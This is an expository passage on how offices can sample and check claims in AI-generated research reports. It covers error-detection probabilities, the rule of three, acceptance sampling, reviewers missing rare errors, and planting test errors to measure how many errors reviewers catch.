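Each checked claim has a chance $pd$ of being both wrong and caught, so the chance of catching no errors in $n$ claims is $(1-pd)^n$. This is an approximation for reports much longer than the sample, and its error is small when the sample is ten claims out of 100.

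Huang and colleagues found that 27 percent of the ordinary claims they tested were unsupported. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches every error in the claims they check has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one by checking ten claims. If only 2 percent of the claims are wrong, the chance falls to 18 percent, and the reviewer would need to check about 150 claims to raise it to 95 percent.

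But reviewers miss some errors. Huang's specialists caught between 53 and 73 percent of planted errors, so $d = 0.6$ is a reasonable guess. At an error rate of 2 percent, the number of claims needed then rises from about 150 to about 250. The table shows the effect on a sample of ten, and on the rule of checking ten more claims after a single error.

| Share of claims that are wrong | At least one error found in ten, $d = 1$ | At least one error found in ten, $d = 0.6$ | Report passes the two-stage rule, $d = 1$ | Report passes the two-stage rule, $d = 0.6$ |
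|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 11% | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 26% | 79% | 91% |
| 10% | 65% | 46% | 48% | 72% |
| 20% | 89% | 72% | 14% | 38% |
| 27% | 96% | 83% | 5% | 23% |

Checking ten claims is enough to expose most very bad reports, because a report that is nearly all correct would rarely have two errors among ten. A good report will usually produce a clean sample, but a mediocre one quite often will too. With $d = 0.6$, a report in which a tenth of the claims are wrong passes 72 percent of the time.

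Checking more claims can't fully solve this in a single report. If two of 100 claims are wrong, a reviewer who recognizes every error would have to check 78 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who recognizes 60 percent of errors could check all 100 and still have a 16 percent chance of missing both.

The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer never mistakes a correct claim for an error. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw three passages rejected about 16 percent of the right answers. At that rate, someone checking ten correct claims has an 83 percent chance of rejecting at least one. An error should therefore count toward rejection only after the reviewer has opened the full source and written down what is wrong.

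### The rule of three

A reviewer who finds no errors can still calculate how many there might be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a quick way to do this when a series of operations had no deaths or complications. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$, provided that $n$ is more than 30.

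The 3 comes from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 30 claims with no errors found are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 percent, and 150 with up to 2 percent. For ten claims the exact limit is 26 percent, nearly the rate that Huang and colleagues found. If the reviewer recognizes only 60 percent of errors, dividing by 0.6 raises that limit to 43 percent.

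The rule also shows how much checking it takes before anyone can safely stop. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on how much time AI saves, derives the error rate below which checking a draft costs more time than it saves:

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average time to find an error that is present, $c$ is the time lost if the error gets through, and $R$ is the time to fix it beforehand. In Lijo's example these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, so checking takes more time than it saves when fewer than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error. But to establish that the rate is that low, the reviewer has to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. Those drafts must also be of the same kind, so a clean record on market summaries would be weak evidence about medical reviews.

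### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long had to judge large batches by checking a few items, a method called acceptance sampling. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, the US military first used it to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle.

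A basic plan has two numbers, the sample size $n$ and the largest number of defects $c$ that the buyer will tolerate. The chance of accepting a batch is

$$P_a = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

where $q$ is the share of items that inspection would find defective. For a reviewer, that share is $pd$. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with 52 items and up to three defects. It accepts 93 percent of batches in which 3 percent of the items are defective, 50 percent of those with 7 percent, and 22 percent of those with 10 percent. So even 52 claims per report, checked perfectly, would not separate good reports from fairly bad ones very sharply.

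Someone choosing a plan has to balance the chance of rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk) against the chance of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk). With $d = 0.6$, the two-stage rule would reject 2 percent of reports with a 2 percent error rate and accept 23 percent of reports with a 27 percent error rate. An office that can't tolerate accepting that many bad reports needs a larger sample or a stricter limit.

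What happens after rejection matters as much as the limit. NIST calculates outgoing quality by assuming that workers inspect every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. Outgoing quality is then worst when incoming batches are middling, because very bad batches nearly always fail and get repaired, while middling ones often pass. With the 52-item plan, the share of defective outgoing items peaks at about 3.7 percent, when 6 percent of incoming items are defective.

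A new AI report costs a few dollars and takes a few minutes, so an office can easily skip the repair and generate another. If the system keeps producing reports with a 27 percent error rate and each has a 23 percent chance of passing, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one of three will pass, even though it is no better than the rejected ones. After a rejection, someone should either check every claim the office plans to use or change how the system does the research, and reviewers should check a larger sample of claims in the next report.

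### Why the marked claims need a separate count

The ten random claims help a reviewer judge how accurate the unmarked part of a report is, because every unmarked claim had the same chance of selection. This works even if the errors are bunched in one section, as long as the computer picks individual claims. Ten consecutive sentences from one page would be a much worse sample.

The five marked claims help the reviewer decide whether the office can rely on the recommendation. Errors in these claims would do the most damage, and some of the claims may also be the most likely to be wrong. If three of the five fail, the recommendation is in doubt, but that doesn't mean 60 percent of the report is wrong. The other 95 claims could also contain errors even if all five are sound. Huang's 27 percent calls for the same caution because it also came from a weighted sample.

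The reviewer should count errors in the marked claims and the randomly chosen claims separately, because the limit of two errors applies only to the random ones. A single error in a marked claim can be enough to invalidate the recommendation.

A rough calculation can help decide which claims to mark. If checking a claim takes $t$ minutes and an error that gets through costs $C$ minutes to put right, the check saves time on average when

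$$p \times d \times C > t$$

With $t = 2.53$ and $d = 0.6$, a claim with a 27 percent chance of being wrong is worth checking if an error would waste more than 16 minutes. At a 2 percent chance, the threshold rises to about three and a half hours. A wrong date in a background paragraph would rarely waste that much time, but a wrong savings figure that led the office to equip thousands of homes would waste far more.

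The number of marked claims to check grows with each new report that somebody will act on. But to estimate the average error rate of one system's reports, the office needs about 150 random claims whether it has twenty reports or 200. If the reviewer found no errors in the 200 random claims from the twenty reports, the rule of three would put the system's error rate on unmarked claims below 1.5 percent for a perfect reviewer, or 2.5 percent with $d = 0.6$.

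Suppose the number of reports doubles to forty, but the reviewer still has 31 hours and the office will act on only twenty of the reports. The first four steps in the table of hours take 22 hours for those twenty. Checking a random sample of 150 claims spread over all forty takes another 6.3 hours, for a total of about 28.5. Each report contributes only about four claims to the sample, so the reviewer can use it to detect that the system has got worse, but probably not to identify which report is bad.

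### Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

So far we have assumed that $d$ stays the same whatever the error rate, which is probably too optimistic. People searching for something rare tend to miss a larger share of it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists at an urban hospital missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1 percent of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 images in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been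 missed in ordinary screening.

The clinic and the study session differed in other ways besides how common cancer was. Still, motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in the radiologists' performance, since they did worse when they believed real patients depended on them.

Laboratory studies have found a similar pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one ($g = -1.80$, a very large effect), but they were not measurably worse at telling targets from everything else. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

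Reviewers may also miss errors because their minds wander. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time. Shorter sessions might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but not one who has come to assume that every claim is fine.

Adding reviewers is a weaker remedy than it seems. In a laboratory study that Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed, students looked for cancerous blood cells that made up 10 percent of the images. On average they missed 51.1 percent of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person has a chance $a$ of being right, the chance that at least two of three are right is

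$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$$

which is lower than $a$ whenever $a$ is below one half. Two reviewers of an AI report should therefore not vote. If either one finds an error, somebody should open the source and settle it, at the price of more false alarms.

All of these people were looking at pictures. Checking a sentence against its source is a different task, so the size of the effect may not carry over. In an experiment closer to this task, Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate ten times lower than the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate, and so let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. A person who has heard that a new model hardly ever makes mistakes might well check less too.

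*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on managing AI output where mistakes do serious harm, argues that better AI can increase the work of checking. It also points out that the total number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it makes one and a half times as many harmful approvals. Likewise, an office that receives three times as many reports with half as many errors in each would have one and a half times as many errors in total.

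Rarer errors also make a clean sample less informative. At an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer who recognizes 88 percent of errors must check 169 claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If the reviewer's detection rate fell to 70 percent, as the radiologists' did, the reviewer would have to check 213.

### Planted errors as a running check on reviewers

The value of $d$ matters so much that an office should measure it instead of guessing. Evans and colleagues suggest making inserted cases a routine part of quality control in breast screening, and airports already do something similar. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues describe the practice in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). A program inserts an image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a traveler's bag and notifies the screener immediately afterward that the threat was not real.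 Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training.

For AI reports, a colleague could plant an error in one claim in a copy of each report, choosing a claim the reviewer will check. An office with 20 reports a week would then have 20 results after one week. If the reviewer catches 12, the estimate of $d$ is 60 percent, but anything from about 40 to 80 percent is plausible. If the estimate is still 60 percent after five weeks and 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. A weekly score is therefore too noisy to judge anyone by, though a steady fall over several months would be worth acting on.

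The share of planted errors that the reviewer catches can also be used to roughly estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the reviewer catches a share $d$ of the planted errors and finds $r$ real errors in the checked claims, those claims contained about $r/d$ real errors. For example, if the reviewer finds 12 real errors and $d = 0.6$, the claims contained about 20, so the reviewer missed about eight. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

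If errors are planted anywhere in a report, not just among the claims due for checking, the reviewer will miss most of them because the workflow doesn't direct anyone to check them. The results are useful for testing the workflow, but it would be unfair to judge the reviewer by them.

Planting errors may also improve detection directly, by making errors less rare. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, the 200 random claims from twenty reports contain about four errors. Planting one error in each report raises the total to about 24 errors in 220 claims, or 11 percent. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for two rare shapes among many similar ones. Mixing in extra trials that always contained a target, followed by feedback, raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

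In another of the experiments, the extra trials didn't help participants find a shape that those trials never included. An office that plants only wrong numbers may therefore train its reviewers to miss other kinds of error. The planted errors should also include swapped citations, dropped qualifiers and misread studies, and the mix should change as new kinds of error turn up in real reports.

Other results on planted targets are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only one worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. The field experiment by Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off among 290 people labeling blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. When the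 researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20 to 50 percent, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planting errors is therefore easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss than as a way to help them miss fewer.

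Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every trial, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was no target. So it may be better to tell reviewers which planted errors they caught and missed than to confirm every sound claim they approve.

The planted errors must also never reach the reader. The colleague who plants them should keep a list, and the office should apply the reviewer's corrections to the original report, not to the altered copy. Otherwise a planted error that the reviewer missed could end up in the housing office's budget.
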